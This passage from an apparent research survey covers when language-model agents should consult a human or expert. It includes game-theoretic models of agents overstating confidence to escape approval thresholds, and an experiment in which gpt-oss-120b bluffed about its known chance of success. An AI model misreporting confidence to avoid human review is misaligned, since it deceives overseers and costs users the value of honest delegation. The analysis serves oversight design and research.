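- M₁ and M₂ penalize changes in the total probability of valid responses under the same two kinds of prompt.
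- β and λ set the weight of these penalties.

The first term is the expected score with a minus sign. Suppose z₀ is 0.7 and consulting is worth 0.5. The expected score is 0.52 if q is 0.9 and 0.68 if q is 0.1, so training pushes the model towards answering. If a smaller penalty for asking raises the value of consulting to 0.9, training pushes the model towards asking.

Freezing z₀ prevents the model from reducing its loss just by becoming more confident, which it could do if the confidence came from the model in training. With q at 0.1 and consulting worth 0.5, raising z from 0.7 to 0.9 would increase the calculated score from 0.68 to 0.86, even if the model answered no better. Li and colleagues froze their scoring model to keep the value of a question from shifting in a similar way.

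The researchers compared CAPT with two alternatives. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to consult if A exceeded z₀ and otherwise to give the original model's preferred answer. It dropped KL₁ but kept the other penalties. Soft-target training kept all the penalties and trained the model toward a probability of consulting that rose smoothly with the difference between A and z₀, so a narrow advantage called for a less decisive choice than a wide one.

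Regret is the expected score a model gives up by choosing the worse action. On new questions with offers from the training range, regret fell by 59% to 87% across the three models and three methods, from 0.100–0.129 points per question to 0.016–0.041. Accuracy without an expert changed by at most a percentage point, so the models had learned to make better choices about asking without becoming much more competent.

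Much of that gain didn't require attention to the stated cost. In one control, the researchers shuffled the offers shown to Qwen3-4B so that they no longer matched the training targets. Regret still fell by 56%, compared with 80% under CAPT. Holding the waiting cost fixed during training cut regret by 51%. So a general change in how readily a model asks can look like sensitivity to cost when researchers measure only average regret.

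Training also made the models less consistent. An 80% accurate expert who costs 0.1 points and a 95% accurate one who costs 0.25 are both worth 0.7 points, so a model should make the same decision about both. The researchers tested groups of three offers of equal value. The models gave mixed decisions in 5% to 10% of groups before training and in 11% to 31% afterwards.

The original models were consistent partly because their decisions rarely changed with the offer. If a model's decisions don't depend on the stated cost, it makes the same decision for equivalent offers, and the two controls had inconsistency below 1%. Some of the rise in inconsistency may therefore be a side effect of responding to the cost. At waiting costs of 0.4 to 0.7, which were outside the training range, training increased SmolLM3-3B's regret but reduced that of the other two models.

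### What the calibration result shows

ECE changed by between −0.020 and +0.034 during training. The design made a large change unlikely, so this is only weak evidence that teaching a model when to ask has little effect on its confidence. The researchers computed confidence from the answer probabilities under the answer-only prompt, and all three methods included KL₂, which penalized changes in those same probabilities. The researchers also discarded versions of a model whose accuracy had dropped by more than a percentage point, except in one case where no version met this limit.

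The result therefore shows that developers can improve decisions about asking while largely protecting confidence. It doesn't show that confidence would have stayed the same without the KL penalties, because no run omitted them. Even with the penalties, ECE rose by 0.034, which isn't negligible given that the seven original models had an ECE of only 0.018 to 0.059 on the main set of questions. ECE has no sign, so the increase could reflect either more overconfidence or more underconfidence.

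CAPT also differs from an ordinary query penalty because it scores every decision against the original model's confidence, so the model gains nothing by inflating its confidence. An ordinary penalty subtracts points for each question without making this comparison. The researchers measured only answer probabilities after CAPT training, so its effect on stated confidence is unknown.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used a different kind of supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen3.5-9B to copy the accuracy figure from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was above 1. The model then made the right choice almost every time, even on movie recommendations, which weren't in its training data.

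When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. Its overall success on two sets of decisions dropped to about 84%. It was right only 48% to 68% of the time at a cost ratio of 4, where the exact figure matters because the threshold is 75%. For example, if the true accuracy is 70%, the expected cost of acting is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, which is more than the escalation cost of 1, so the model should escalate. If it invents a figure of 80%, it calculates an expected cost of 0.8 and acts.

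The training had taught the model to apply the rule, but not to judge its own chances. The figures it invented were generally too high, though training may not have caused this, because the model had been overconfident in nearly every condition before training.

Including the penalty in a reinforcement learning reward doesn't guarantee that a model responds to it either. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to load data files whose format it had to guess or test. Each test and each attempt to run code reduced the reward. Training lowered the average number of tests from 2.67 to 2.13, but the model still ran a test before its first attempt every time, even when attempts reduced the reward only slightly and guessing first would have earned more. It learned to vary its approach only when the prompt included estimated probabilities for the possible formats. A penalty can therefore reduce the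 number of questions a model asks without teaching it which ones are worth asking.

### Taking the decision away from the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and have a separate program decide when to consult an expert. You et al. tested this with eight models on 2,000 trivia questions. The expert was Qwen3-32B, which was right about 64% of the time. They collected the models' and the expert's answers in advance, so only the program's choice between them could vary. Each model stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 9. The program consulted the expert when that confidence, corrected using a separate set of questions, was below 0.64 minus the waiting cost.

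Averaged over 18 conditions, this external rule earned 0.180 to 0.273 points more per question than the models' own decisions. In some of those conditions, consulting the expert was a guaranteed loss. There, Gemma-4-E4B still consulted the expert on about 90% of questions when the prompt stated the cost directly, so the rule gained a lot just from not consulting.

A simpler rule did equally well, gaining 0.185 to 0.276 points. It replaced the confidence in each answer with the model's accuracy on the separate questions. If a model is right 45% of the time, this rule always consults the expert at a waiting cost of 0.1 and never at 0.2. In seven of the 18 conditions, the best action is the same at any confidence, so stated confidence could help only in the other 11, where it evidently added little. Gemma's corrected confidence was 0.516 on every question.

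Wang and colleagues also applied the correct rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence to decide when it should abstain. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the average score of all ten models. But every average was still below zero, the score for never answering, because the stated confidence was too high for the rule to screen out enough errors.

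An external rule can therefore correct a model's poor response to the stated cost of an expert, but if the rule relies on the model's confidence, it can't correct that confidence when it is misleading. The models in these tests had not been trained under the rule, so they had never been rewarded for overstating their confidence to avoid consulting the expert.

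## When stated confidence decides whether a human is consulted

An agent that overstates its confidence to avoid triggering a query has the same incentive as a human expert with a stake in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) analyzes such experts. In its example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain and will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if the chance is above some threshold. A proper scoring rule normally keeps the forecaster honest, but a forecaster related to the hall's owner may value the move more than the small loss in score from exaggerating.

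*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) applies this model to AI agents that report their confidence before they may act alone. In this version, the overseer can't change how the agent is rewarded and can only choose the rule for deciding, based on the report, whether the agent may act.

### Two rewards for one number

The model uses five symbols:

- p is the agent's true chance of success if it acts alone. The agent knows p, but the overseer doesn't.
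- r is the confidence the agent reports.
- q(r) is the approval rule, the probability that the overseer lets an agent reporting r act without consulting a human.
- β is the weight of the accuracy score in the agent's reward.
- γ is what the agent gains by acting without consultation.

If the accuracy score is the Brier score, the agent chooses r to maximize

−β(r − p)² + γq(r).

The first term is the agent's average loss from reporting r instead of p. The second is its expected gain from approval. Only the ratio γ/β affects the best report, because doubling both weights doubles the reward for every report.

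Avoiding a query penalty is a gain of this kind. If each query subtracts k from the agent's reward, the expected penalty is k(1 − q(r)), or k − kq(r). The first term is constant, so the agent behaves as if γ were k. In RLCR, the training method of Damani and colleagues, a right answer earns 1 point and β is 1. If training scored the agent's own answer whether or not it consulted anyone, a γ of 0.09 would correspond to a query penalty equal to 9% of the reward for a right answer.

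The overseer gets u_s if the agent acts and succeeds, u_f if it acts and fails, and u_d if a human takes over. Acting alone is better for the overseer when p is above

p_min = (u_d − u_f)/(u_s − u_f).

This is the asking rule in different notation. If success has no penalty, an error has penalty c_w and a query to a perfect human has penalty c_l, the formula gives p_min = 1 − c_l/c_w. Lovén and Tarkoma use a p_min of 0.4 in their example, which fits a query penalty that is 60% of the error penalty.

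### Why the truth stops being the best report

Suppose for the moment that the approval probability rises smoothly with the report, and write q′(r) for its slope. The agent's reward then changes with the report at the rate

−2β(r − p) + γq′(r).

At the honest report, r = p, the first part is zero and only γq′(p) remains. If this term is positive, the agent gains by stating slightly more confidence than it has, because the Brier score penalizes a small exaggeration very little. Suppose γ/β is 0.09 and the approval probability equals the report. An agent that overstates by 0.01 then loses 0.0001β in accuracy and gains 0.0009β from the higher chance of approval, nine times as much.

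Setting the rate to zero gives the size of the distortion when γ is small:

r − p ≈ γq′(p)/(2β).

The exaggeration is proportional to the gain from approval and to how steeply approval rises, and it shrinks as accuracy gets more weight. It lowers the agent's score by about γ²q′(p)²/(4β). For other proper scores, the 2 in the first formula becomes the curvature of the score at p, which measures how quickly the loss from misreporting grows.

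### Why a straight-line rule can't separate the cases

If the approval probability equals the reported confidence, every agent in this example exaggerates by 0.045, except those too close to certainty to add that much. A reader who knows γ/β can subtract 0.045 to recover the agent's actual confidence. The same method works for any affine rule, meaning one whose graph is a straight line.

But an affine rule is a poor way to decide who should act. In the example, an agent with a true chance of 0.1 gets approval 14.5% of the time, although it should always consult a human. An agent with a true chance of 0.9 has to consult a human 5.5% of the time, although it never should. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no affine rule perfectly separates the agents that should act from those that should consult a human. If a rule sometimes approves a report of 0.3, an agent whose true chance is 0.3 can get approval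 by reporting honestly. A perfect rule must therefore give no approval for any report below 0.4. But an affine rule that is zero over that whole range is zero everywhere, so it never approves any agent.

The rule must also withhold full approval from reports between 0.4 and 0.7. If a report of 0.5 had a 50% chance of approval, an agent with a true chance of 0.39 would lose 0.0121β by reporting 0.5 but gain 0.045β from the chance of approval. To deter every agent below 0.4, the approval probability at a report of r can be at most (r − 0.4)²/0.09. That limit is 11% at 0.5, 44% at 0.6 and 100% at 0.7. An agent with a true chance of 0.5 should get full approval, but can get it only by reporting 0.7.

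The overseer's best rule therefore causes the exaggeration. Lovén and Tarkoma show that this happens under every strictly proper score they consider, provided the gain from approval isn't too large. Boutilier had suggested that an overseer might restore honesty by randomizing the decision near the threshold, if the score penalized misreports sharply enough there. Lovén and Tarkoma show that this can't work for smooth scores such as the Brier score, because honesty is best for every agent only if every report is equally likely to be approved.

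### Raising the bar

Under the simplest approval rule, the overseer approves every report at or above a bar b and consults a human about the rest. An agent with p below b can report exactly b, which loses β(b − p)² and gains γ. It does so if b − p is at most √(γ/β), which is 0.3 in the example.

If the overseer sets the bar at 0.4, which would be right if agents reported honestly, every agent with a true chance of 0.1 or more of being correct proceeds without a human being consulted. Suppose that all chances from 0 to 1 are equally common and that an error counts as a loss of 1. The overseer then loses 0.045 more per case than with perfect decisions, which is a quarter of the 0.18 per case that perfect decisions would save compared with always consulting a human.

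Lovén and Tarkoma solve this by setting the bar, which they call the reserve, at 0.7. An agent with a true chance of 0.3 would lose 0.16β by claiming 0.7, more than the 0.09β it would gain, so it reports 0.3 and the overseer consults a human. An agent with a true chance of 0.5 would lose only 0.04β, so it reports 0.7 and acts. Agents above 0.7 can report honestly and still act. The overseer therefore approves exactly the agents whose true chance is at least 0.4, as it would if it could see p directly.

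Under the Brier score, the right bar is p_min + √(γ/β), capped at 1. Lovén and Tarkoma give the bar of 0.7 for γ/β = 0.09. The other rows of the table use their formula for cases their paper doesn't work out.

| γ/β | Bar | Lowest true chance that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

If the developer doubles the query penalty and leaves the bar at 0.7, agents with a chance as low as 0.28 pass it, and the overseer has to raise the bar to about 0.82 to stop them. Above a ratio of 0.36, some agents with a chance below 0.4 will even claim certainty to avoid the query penalty, so no bar separates the cases perfectly.

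The right bar depends on the score but not on how common hard cases are. For a p_min of 0.6 and a ratio of 0.04, the bar is 0.8 under the Brier score and 0.731 under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score also allows a bar at any finite penalty, because it penalizes a false claim of certainty infinitely. However, Tan and colleagues found that adding a logarithmic term to the reward led a model to give up on questions it could have answered.

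The approval probability doesn't have to jump from 0 to 1 at the bar. In the example, it can rise in a straight line from 0 at 0.55 to 1 at 0.7 and separate the cases equally well. Any slower rise makes some agents just above 0.4 stop short of full approval. But if the steepest allowed rise is 10% slower than this, the best rule loses less than 0.02% of what perfect decisions would save, again assuming all chances are equally common.

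When no bar works, Lovén and Tarkoma propose approving claims of certainty only some of the time. At a ratio of 0.5, the overseer would approve 72% of them. This lowers the expected gain from claiming certainty enough to deter every agent whose chance is below 0.4, but good agents also have to consult a human 28% of the time. Lovén and Tarkoma leave open whether a rule that approves some weaker agents could do better. A calculation that assumes all chances are equally common shows that it can. Approving every claim of certainty lets in agents with a chance as low as 0.29 but achieves 97% of the possible saving, compared with 72% for the proposed rule.

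### What the report is worth to anyone else

With the bar at 0.7, the overseer makes the right decision every time, but a reported 0.7 can mean any true chance from 0.4 to 0.7. If all chances are equally common, agents that report 0.7 succeed 55% of the time. The overseer can't undo this exaggeration for an individual case, unlike the exaggeration of 0.045 under the straight-line rule, because agents with different true chances all report 0.7.

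Lovén and Tarkoma say this exaggeration doesn't matter if the report is used only to decide on approval. It does matter if someone else acts on the number, as when a clinician reads a triage score or an insurer sets a premium, or if someone averages many reports, because exaggerations in the same direction don't cancel out. People can also use an agent's log in these ways. Suppose a second reviewer wants to check every case with a chance of success below 0.6. The agent states 0.7 for the cases at both 0.45 and 0.65, so this reviewer has to check all of them or miss some that needed checking.

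The ECE would barely reflect the problem. Under the same assumption, 30% of all reports are 0.7 and overstate success by 15 points on average, while the rest are honest. This gives an ECE of 0.045, even though the overseer can no longer use the reports to distinguish between the cases closest to the threshold.

### How many outcomes it takes to notice

An overseer can't detect exaggeration from a single outcome, because an agent that has a 0.5 chance of success and reports 0.7 looks the same as a better agent that reports 0.7 honestly. The overseer has to compare the agent's reports with its success rate over many cases. Lovén and Tarkoma show that detecting an exaggeration of size Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² outcomes. The random error in a success rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so detecting an exaggeration half as large takes four times as many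 cases.

If agents report 0.7 but succeed 55% of the time, the gap equals two standard errors after about 44 outcomes. This takes about 360 outcomes if they succeed 65% of the time, and about 8,600 if they succeed 69% of the time. At each of these counts, the observed gap would exceed two standard errors only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires roughly twice as many outcomes. Under this model, the smallest exaggerations, from agents just below the bar, should therefore go unnoticed longest.

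The reports can provide a quicker sign of exaggeration. In the example, many agents would report exactly 0.7 and none would report anything between 0.4 and 0.7. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that honest reports with a smooth distribution can't pile up on one number. But language models often favor a few round numbers, so a cluster at 0.7 is weak evidence of exaggeration. A better test would be to move the bar and see whether the cluster moves with it. If it does, the agents are responding to the bar, but the test doesn't show which of them exaggerate.

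### If the agent doesn't play along

The case for raising the bar depends on the agent exaggerating whenever that benefits it. This is doubtful for models that only read about the incentive in a prompt, since those tested by You and colleagues often consulted an expert even when doing so guaranteed a loss. If the bar is 0.7, an honest agent would consult a human whenever its confidence is between 0.4 and 0.7, although it should act alone in all of those cases.

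The next table extends the example to honest agents. It shows the overseer's average loss per case compared with perfect decisions. As before, all chances are equally common and each error counts as a loss of 1.

| Bar | Agent exaggerates when it pays | Agent is always honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.045 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.045 |

Raising the confidence threshold to 0.7 for an honest agent is as harmful as leaving it at 0.4 for an agent that overstates its confidence. An overseer who doesn't know which kind of agent they have can limit the loss to 0.011 by setting the threshold halfway between the two, at 0.55.

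The model also assumes that the agent estimates its chance of success correctly. If the true chance is 0.3 but the agent estimates 0.45, it will report 0.7 and proceed without consulting a human. Raising the confidence threshold can correct for deliberate exaggeration but not for this kind of error.

### Knowing what approval is worth

The overseer has to know γ/β to set the bar. If the true ratio is half the assumed 0.09, a bar of 0.7 wrongly keeps agents with chances between 0.40 and 0.49 from acting alone. Lovén and Tarkoma acknowledge that the ratio depends on how the agent was trained, so any error in the overseer's estimate of it makes the bar inaccurate too.

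Boutilier studied this kind of uncertainty in a different remedy, a payment that cancels the expert's gain from the decision. If the decision maker's estimate of that gain can be off by up to δ, his bound for the Brier score allows a misreport of up to √(δ/β). For example, an error of 0.01β allows a misreport of up to 0.1. Boutilier also considered keeping the threshold secret, which reduces the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it. The threshold would also be hard to keep secret during training, since the agent's rewards depend on it.

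Many rewards give stated confidence no weight, as in the experiments that trained agents to ask better questions. If such a reward also penalizes queries triggered by low confidence, β is zero and the agent loses no reward by claiming enough confidence to pass any threshold. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma (2026)*, a companion paper by Lovén, Tarkoma and three colleagues, argues that a policy can't maximize helpfulness, calibration and autonomy at once when there are tasks it can't do reliably. According to the paper, standard reinforcement learning and RLHF avoid this conflict only because they don't attempt calibration.

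The model fixes the value of approval at γ, but it may also vary from case to case, because an agent trained to complete tasks also loses reward when it acts and fails. Suppose training penalizes the agent by the actual loss each error or query causes, plus an extra s for each query. Its gain from acting alone is then s + c_l − (1 − p)c_w. At p_min the last two terms cancel, leaving s, so the right bar is p_min + √(s/β).

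This extension of the model implies that a penalty equal to the real loss from a query needn't distort reports. With no surcharge, an agent below the threshold would rather ask than act, so it has no reason to exaggerate. Boutilier makes the same point about experts who want the same decisions as the decision maker. But even a moderate surcharge requires a strong accuracy score. In the ten-task example, p_min was 0.75 and the surcharge was 1, so no bar would work unless β was at least 16, even though the loss from an error was only 4.

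Both models also require a score for every report, including those that send a case to a human. Those reports can be scored if the human's answer shows whether the agent's answer was right, but may not be scorable if the agent proposed an action that nobody then took. Boutilier notes that earlier work on decision markets ran into incentive problems when people could observe only the outcome of the chosen decision.

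### More than one number

A deployed agent may have to report several things, such as its chance of completing a task and its chance of causing no damage. The right bar is then a boundary in two or more dimensions. Suppose the overseer wants both chances to be at least 0.4, the penalty ratio is again 0.09, and the Brier score applies to both. Raising each bar to 0.7 works for an agent at 0.4 and 0.8, which only has to exaggerate the first number, by 0.3. An agent at 0.45 on both also qualifies, but it would have to exaggerate each number by 0.25. It would lose 0.125β by doing so, more than the 0.09β it would gain, so it doesn't clear the raised bars.

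Lovén and Tarkoma prove in general that sharp corners in the set of acceptable cases cause wrongful rejections of this kind. Under other scores, the penalty for an exaggeration also depends on its direction and the agent's starting point, which makes the boundary harder to set.

### Whether training reaches the best report

Training usually changes a model in small steps, and a small exaggeration may gain nothing when the threshold for consulting a human is sharp. If the threshold is 0.7, an agent with a true 0.5 chance of success is worse off reporting 0.6 than 0.5. It has to try reporting 0.7 before it can learn that doing so earns more reward.

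A rough calculation with Lovén and Tarkoma's objective shows how much this could matter. It assumes that the agent's reports for such a case vary randomly around an average, and that training moves the average in whichever direction raises the expected reward. If the standard deviation is 0.05, almost no reports reach the bar and the average stays at 0.50. If it is 0.1, about 2% reach it at first, which is enough for training to raise the average to about 0.67.

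If the approval probability rises along the curve (r − 0.4)²/0.09 instead of jumping at a sharp bar, every small increase in reported confidence above 0.5 raises the reward until the report reaches 0.7. The best report is the same under both rules, but training could reach it much more easily with the curve. A sharp bar might therefore keep reports honest for longer, though it would then reject honest agents whose confidence is between 0.4 and 0.7.

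*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* reports that an experiment with 540 configurations confirmed all five of the paper's predictions. The experiment used best-of-N selection, which generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. Because this method can jump to a distant report without small steps in between, the experiment is better evidence of which reports the objective favors than of how quickly a model would learn to make them.

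## A language model told its own chance of success

An agent may overstate its confidence because it misjudges its chance of success, or because it misreports an accurate estimate. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) separated these causes by telling a language model its true chance of success and recording what it then reported. Unlike the agent in Lovén and Tarkoma's model, this one earns no reward for accurate reports, so only its reputation discourages it from overstating its chances.

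### The game

A user has two tasks, one per round. If she does a task herself, she always succeeds and gets a reward of 1, minus 0.50 for her effort, which leaves her with 0.50. She can also delegate it to the agent for a fee of 0.10, but she gets the reward only if the agent succeeds. Each task is either easy for the agent, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. Delegating is worth 0.75 to her on average if the task is easy and 0.05 if it is hard. She does better by delegating when the agent's chance of success is above 60%.

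Only the agent knows whether the task is easy. It reports either high confidence (0.85) or low confidence (0.15), and it earns the fee whenever the user delegates, even if it then fails.

The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or whether its ability is high or low. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most. A high-ability agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a low-ability agent finds 20% easy. The user revises her beliefs about both traits after each report. She sees the outcome only if she delegates the task, and she then revises her beliefs again.

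### Why honest reporting breaks down

Suppose the user believes that every agent tells the truth. She then takes a high report as proof that the task is easy, and since easy tasks fail 15% of the time, she puts any failure down to bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore report high confidence, collect the fee and lose no trust when it fails. If it reported low confidence, it would lose the fee and also look less able. It does better by bluffing, so a user who understands the game can't go on believing that every agent is honest. (The proof excludes final rounds in which another equilibrium would be better for both sides. Without that condition honesty can survive, but only where the agent earns the same from either report.)

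In the last round the agent has no future fee to lose, so a strategic agent reports high confidence on every task. The user may still delegate. If she thinks half of all agents are honest and half are able, she expects 75 high reports from 100 tasks, 50 of them for easy tasks. Tasks with a high report then succeed 61.7% of the time, which is just enough to make delegating worthwhile.

In the first round, a bluff can cost the agent the next fee. Let δ be the weight the agent gives the first round and 1 − δ the weight it gives the second. If one failure would end the user's trust, bluffing on a hard task gains the agent δ fees now and loses it 0.85 × (1 − δ) fees later on average. Bluffing on every hard task is profitable when δ is above 0.46. At δ = 0.65, for example, the agent gains 0.65 fees and loses about 0.30.

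A more patient agent bluffs on only some of its hard tasks. If it never bluffed, the user would again attribute failures to bad luck, and bluffing would carry no penalty. With even odds on both traits, the paper's formulas give a bluffing rate of about 65% of hard tasks, which doesn't change as the agent becomes still more patient. If the user trusts the agent enough to forgive a failure, the agent bluffs on every hard task at any δ.

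### Hiding a likely failure

When the user does a task herself, she never learns whether the agent would have failed. An agent with a hard task can therefore protect its record by reporting low confidence and giving up the fee. This incentive to leave work to a human works against a query penalty. Low confidence is also accurate on a hard task, so concern for its record makes the agent more honest.

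A false low report on an easy task is harder to explain. Arghal and colleagues show that, in equilibrium, it never benefits the agent if the user delegates only after high reports. It requires a user who treats low confidence as at least as good a sign of an easy task as high confidence. She can do so only if she thinks fewer than half of agents are honest, because honest agents report all their easy tasks as high. Strategic agents then report easy tasks as low to get the work, and report some hard tasks as high. If the user turns down the high reports, she never sees the agents attempt those hard tasks, which they would probably fail.

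### A false report without ignorance

The researchers had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, play the agent. They told it the rules, its true chance of success on the task, the user's current beliefs about the agent, and the value of δ. They also told it that it was strategic and of high ability, that a strategic agent's signal need not match its true probability, and that it should maximize its total payoff. Before reporting, it had to write down the payoff it expected in each round from each of the two reports.

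The experiment varied the user's belief that the agent was honest and her belief that it was able, each across five values from 10% to 90%, and set δ to 0.05, 0.25, 0.45 or 0.65. For each of the 100 combinations, it asked the model for 20 reports about an easy task and 20 about a hard one. All but one of the 4,000 runs gave a valid report. There was no user reply and no second round, so the experiment measured only first-round reports.

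The model claimed high confidence on 56.0% of hard tasks and 98.3% of easy ones. The tasks were hypothetical and the prompt gave the model its chance of success, so ignorance can't explain the false reports, in which it claimed more confidence than it knew was justified.

The table compares the share of hard tasks on which the model bluffed with the share in equilibrium.

| User's trust in the agent | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
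|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives a failure: model | 55.0% | 64.3% | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| Survives a failure: equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ends after a failure: model | 57.2% | 58.9% | 53.3% | 68.9% |
| Ends after a failure: equilibrium | 56.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 100% |
| Too low for a prediction: model | 37.8% | 50.0% | 46.1% | 53.3% |

When a failure would end the user's trust, the model's rate of bluffing was steady up to δ = 0.45 and then rose, as the theory predicts. But it rose in the same way when a failure would do no harm, although the agent should always bluff in that case. The payoffs the model wrote down suggest that it held back because it misjudged the user. It gave her a 68% chance of accepting a high report when she was certain to accept, and it expected only 44% of the next fee when that fee was guaranteed. If so, a model that predicted the user better would bluff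 more under the same instructions.

### When the model must judge its own chances

A real agent has to estimate its chance of success, which makes a false report harder to tell from an honest mistake. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates the two by asking a model for its belief in one prompt and pressuring it to lie in another. One category of that benchmark skips the first step because the prompt already supplies the facts, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). Telling gpt-oss-120b its chance of success also makes it unnecessary to ask for the model's belief. In a second experiment, Arghal and colleagues compared two prompts instead.

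The model answered multiple-choice math questions and stated its confidence in each answer as a number between 0 and 1. The table covers 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 different questions. In each pair, the model answered the same question once in a plain prompt and once as a strategic agent in the first round of the game.

| Measure | Plain prompt | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
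| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy when stated confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The model was already overconfident without any incentive, and the game doubled the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy. Stated confidence rose by only 3.5 points, while accuracy fell by 6.1. The researchers couldn't explain the fall, which stayed about the same size when they shortened the game prompt, allowed longer output or removed the instruction to reason. The doubling is therefore weaker evidence of deliberate exaggeration than if it had come from stated confidence alone.

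More importantly, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only half as well in the game as in the plain prompt. The model also used much less of the scale. In the game, 56% of its reports were exactly 1.0 and 94% were multiples of 0.1, compared with 10% at such multiples in the plain prompt. A user who delegates only when the model's confidence is above 90% would have been right to trust the plain reports more, even though average confidence above that threshold was nearly the same in both conditions.

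On questions where the model stated less than 60% confidence in the plain prompt, it stated at least 60% in the game 65% of the time. Some of these increases may have happened by chance, because a model that samples its responses can give a different number each time it is asked. But its average confidence on these questions was 30% in the plain prompt, so many of the increases must have been large.

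### What the exaggeration costs the user

Compared with doing a task herself, the user gains 0.25 by delegating an easy one and loses 0.45 by delegating a hard one. Suppose an able agent receives 100 tasks, 80 of them easy. If the agent is honest, she gains 80 × 0.25 = 20. At the rates measured in the first experiment, the agent reports high confidence on about 79 easy tasks and 11 hard ones, and her gain falls to about 14.6.

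Knowing that the agent exaggerates doesn't help her here, because she still can't tell the 11 hard tasks from the 79 easy ones, and delegating all of them is better than delegating none. With a low-ability agent, she would gain 5 from honest reports but lose about 15 by believing exaggerated ones. If she knew the agent exaggerated, she would refuse to delegate and avoid the loss, but she still couldn't get the gain of 5.

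Arghal and colleagues made this calculation for both rounds at all the beliefs in their grid, assuming that the user's beliefs match the actual shares of honest and able agents. A user who takes reports at face value loses 68% of the gains that honest reports would have given her. Of that loss, 71% (about 48% of the possible gains) comes from information that the reports no longer carry, so even a user who knows exactly how the agent reports can't recover it. She could recover the remaining 20% of the possible gains by responding better to the reports.

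If every agent is strategic, a trusting user is worse off than with no agent unless at least 64% of agents are able. When more than 73% are able, the trusting user does better than a user who knows the reporting rule but keeps the beliefs from the grid, because that user turns down too many good agents.

These figures depend heavily on the second round, which the researchers assumed rather than measured. They had every strategic agent report high confidence on every second-round task, as the theory predicts, and 66% of the trusting user's loss comes from that round. In the example with the able agent, the user loses 27% of the possible gain to exaggeration in the first round and 45% in the second. The model bluffed less than the theory predicted in the first round, so it might also bluff less than predicted in the second.

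They also applied the high-ability agent's reporting rates to low-ability agents. In 20 of the situations, they told the model that it had low ability, and it bluffed 11 points less often, so applying the high-ability rates somewhat overstates the loss.

### Playing a part

The prompt cast the model as a strategic agent and told it to maximize its payoff, so its bluffs may show only that it followed instructions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) urges caution about such results, arguing that research on AI "scheming" is repeating methodological errors from the ape-language studies of the 1960s and 1970s, and that the subject invites motivated reasoning.

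Arghal and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt on the same grid. The table gives the bluffing rate for the five they analyzed.

| What the prompt described and asked for | Bluffs on hard tasks |
|---|---|
| The rules and what each side knows; report only | 85.9% |
| Also that the user is rational; report only | 82.9% |
| Also that the user is rational; report and a prediction of her decision | 71.4% |
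| Also how the report affects round two; report after considering both rounds | 62.4% |
| Also how the report affects round two; report after stating all four payoffs | 56.0% |

Bluffing was common under all five wordings, and the headline figure comes from the one that produced the least. The result therefore doesn't depend on any one of them, although the rate of bluffing clearly varies with the wording.

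The sixth version gave the payoffs, the beliefs and the chance of success but didn't explain what the user wanted. The model often assumed that dishonest agents report the opposite of the truth, and it reported low confidence on easy tasks to win the fee. The researchers excluded these runs because they attributed the behavior to the missing description. The model may also have been drawing on a stock idea of how a dishonest agent behaves.

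Some evidence suggests that the model did more than play the part of a liar. By its own figures, one report was better than the other in 2,746 runs of the main experiment, and it chose the better report in 95.2% of them. It also bluffed more when the first round mattered more. So its reports followed the payoffs, but the prompt had also told it to pursue them.

None of the controls offered the same fee without describing the model as strategic, so they can't separate the fee's effect on bluffing from the role's. A better test would keep the fee but remove the word "strategic" and the instruction to maximize payoff. For now, the experiment is good evidence that a model can misreport a probability it was given, but weak evidence that it would do so unprompted.

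The experiment also doesn't show that training would produce such behavior. Arghal and colleagues suggest that human feedback could give a model an incentive to be relied on, but they didn't train the model. They tested only one model, and in the main experiment it had to choose either 0.15 or 0.85, so it couldn't exaggerate slightly.

### A fee for acting and a penalty for asking

Within a single round, a fee of 0.10 for each delegated task gives an agent the same incentive as a query penalty of 0.10, as in Lovén and Tarkoma's model. But the fee is the agent's only reward in this game, and the agent loses nothing in that round if the task fails. If a failure reduced its reward by 1, as it could in ordinary training, overstating its confidence on a hard task would gain it 0.10 and lose it 0.85 on average, so the agent would do better to report low confidence.

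The agent in the game also gets no useful answer when the user does the work. Both differences make overstatement more attractive in the game than under a query penalty of the same size. Reputation makes it less attractive, because the agent in the game may lose future fees when a bluff fails, while an agent in training may face no user who remembers its last report.

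## Cautious agents and a mentor whose answer binds them

An agent can learn to ask less without being rewarded for it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that lets a mentor, a trusted human or policy, make decisions while it is unsure how the world works. It asks less as its observations rule out possibilities. The agent doesn't report its confidence to anyone, so it can't overstate it.

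### Planning for the worst plausible world

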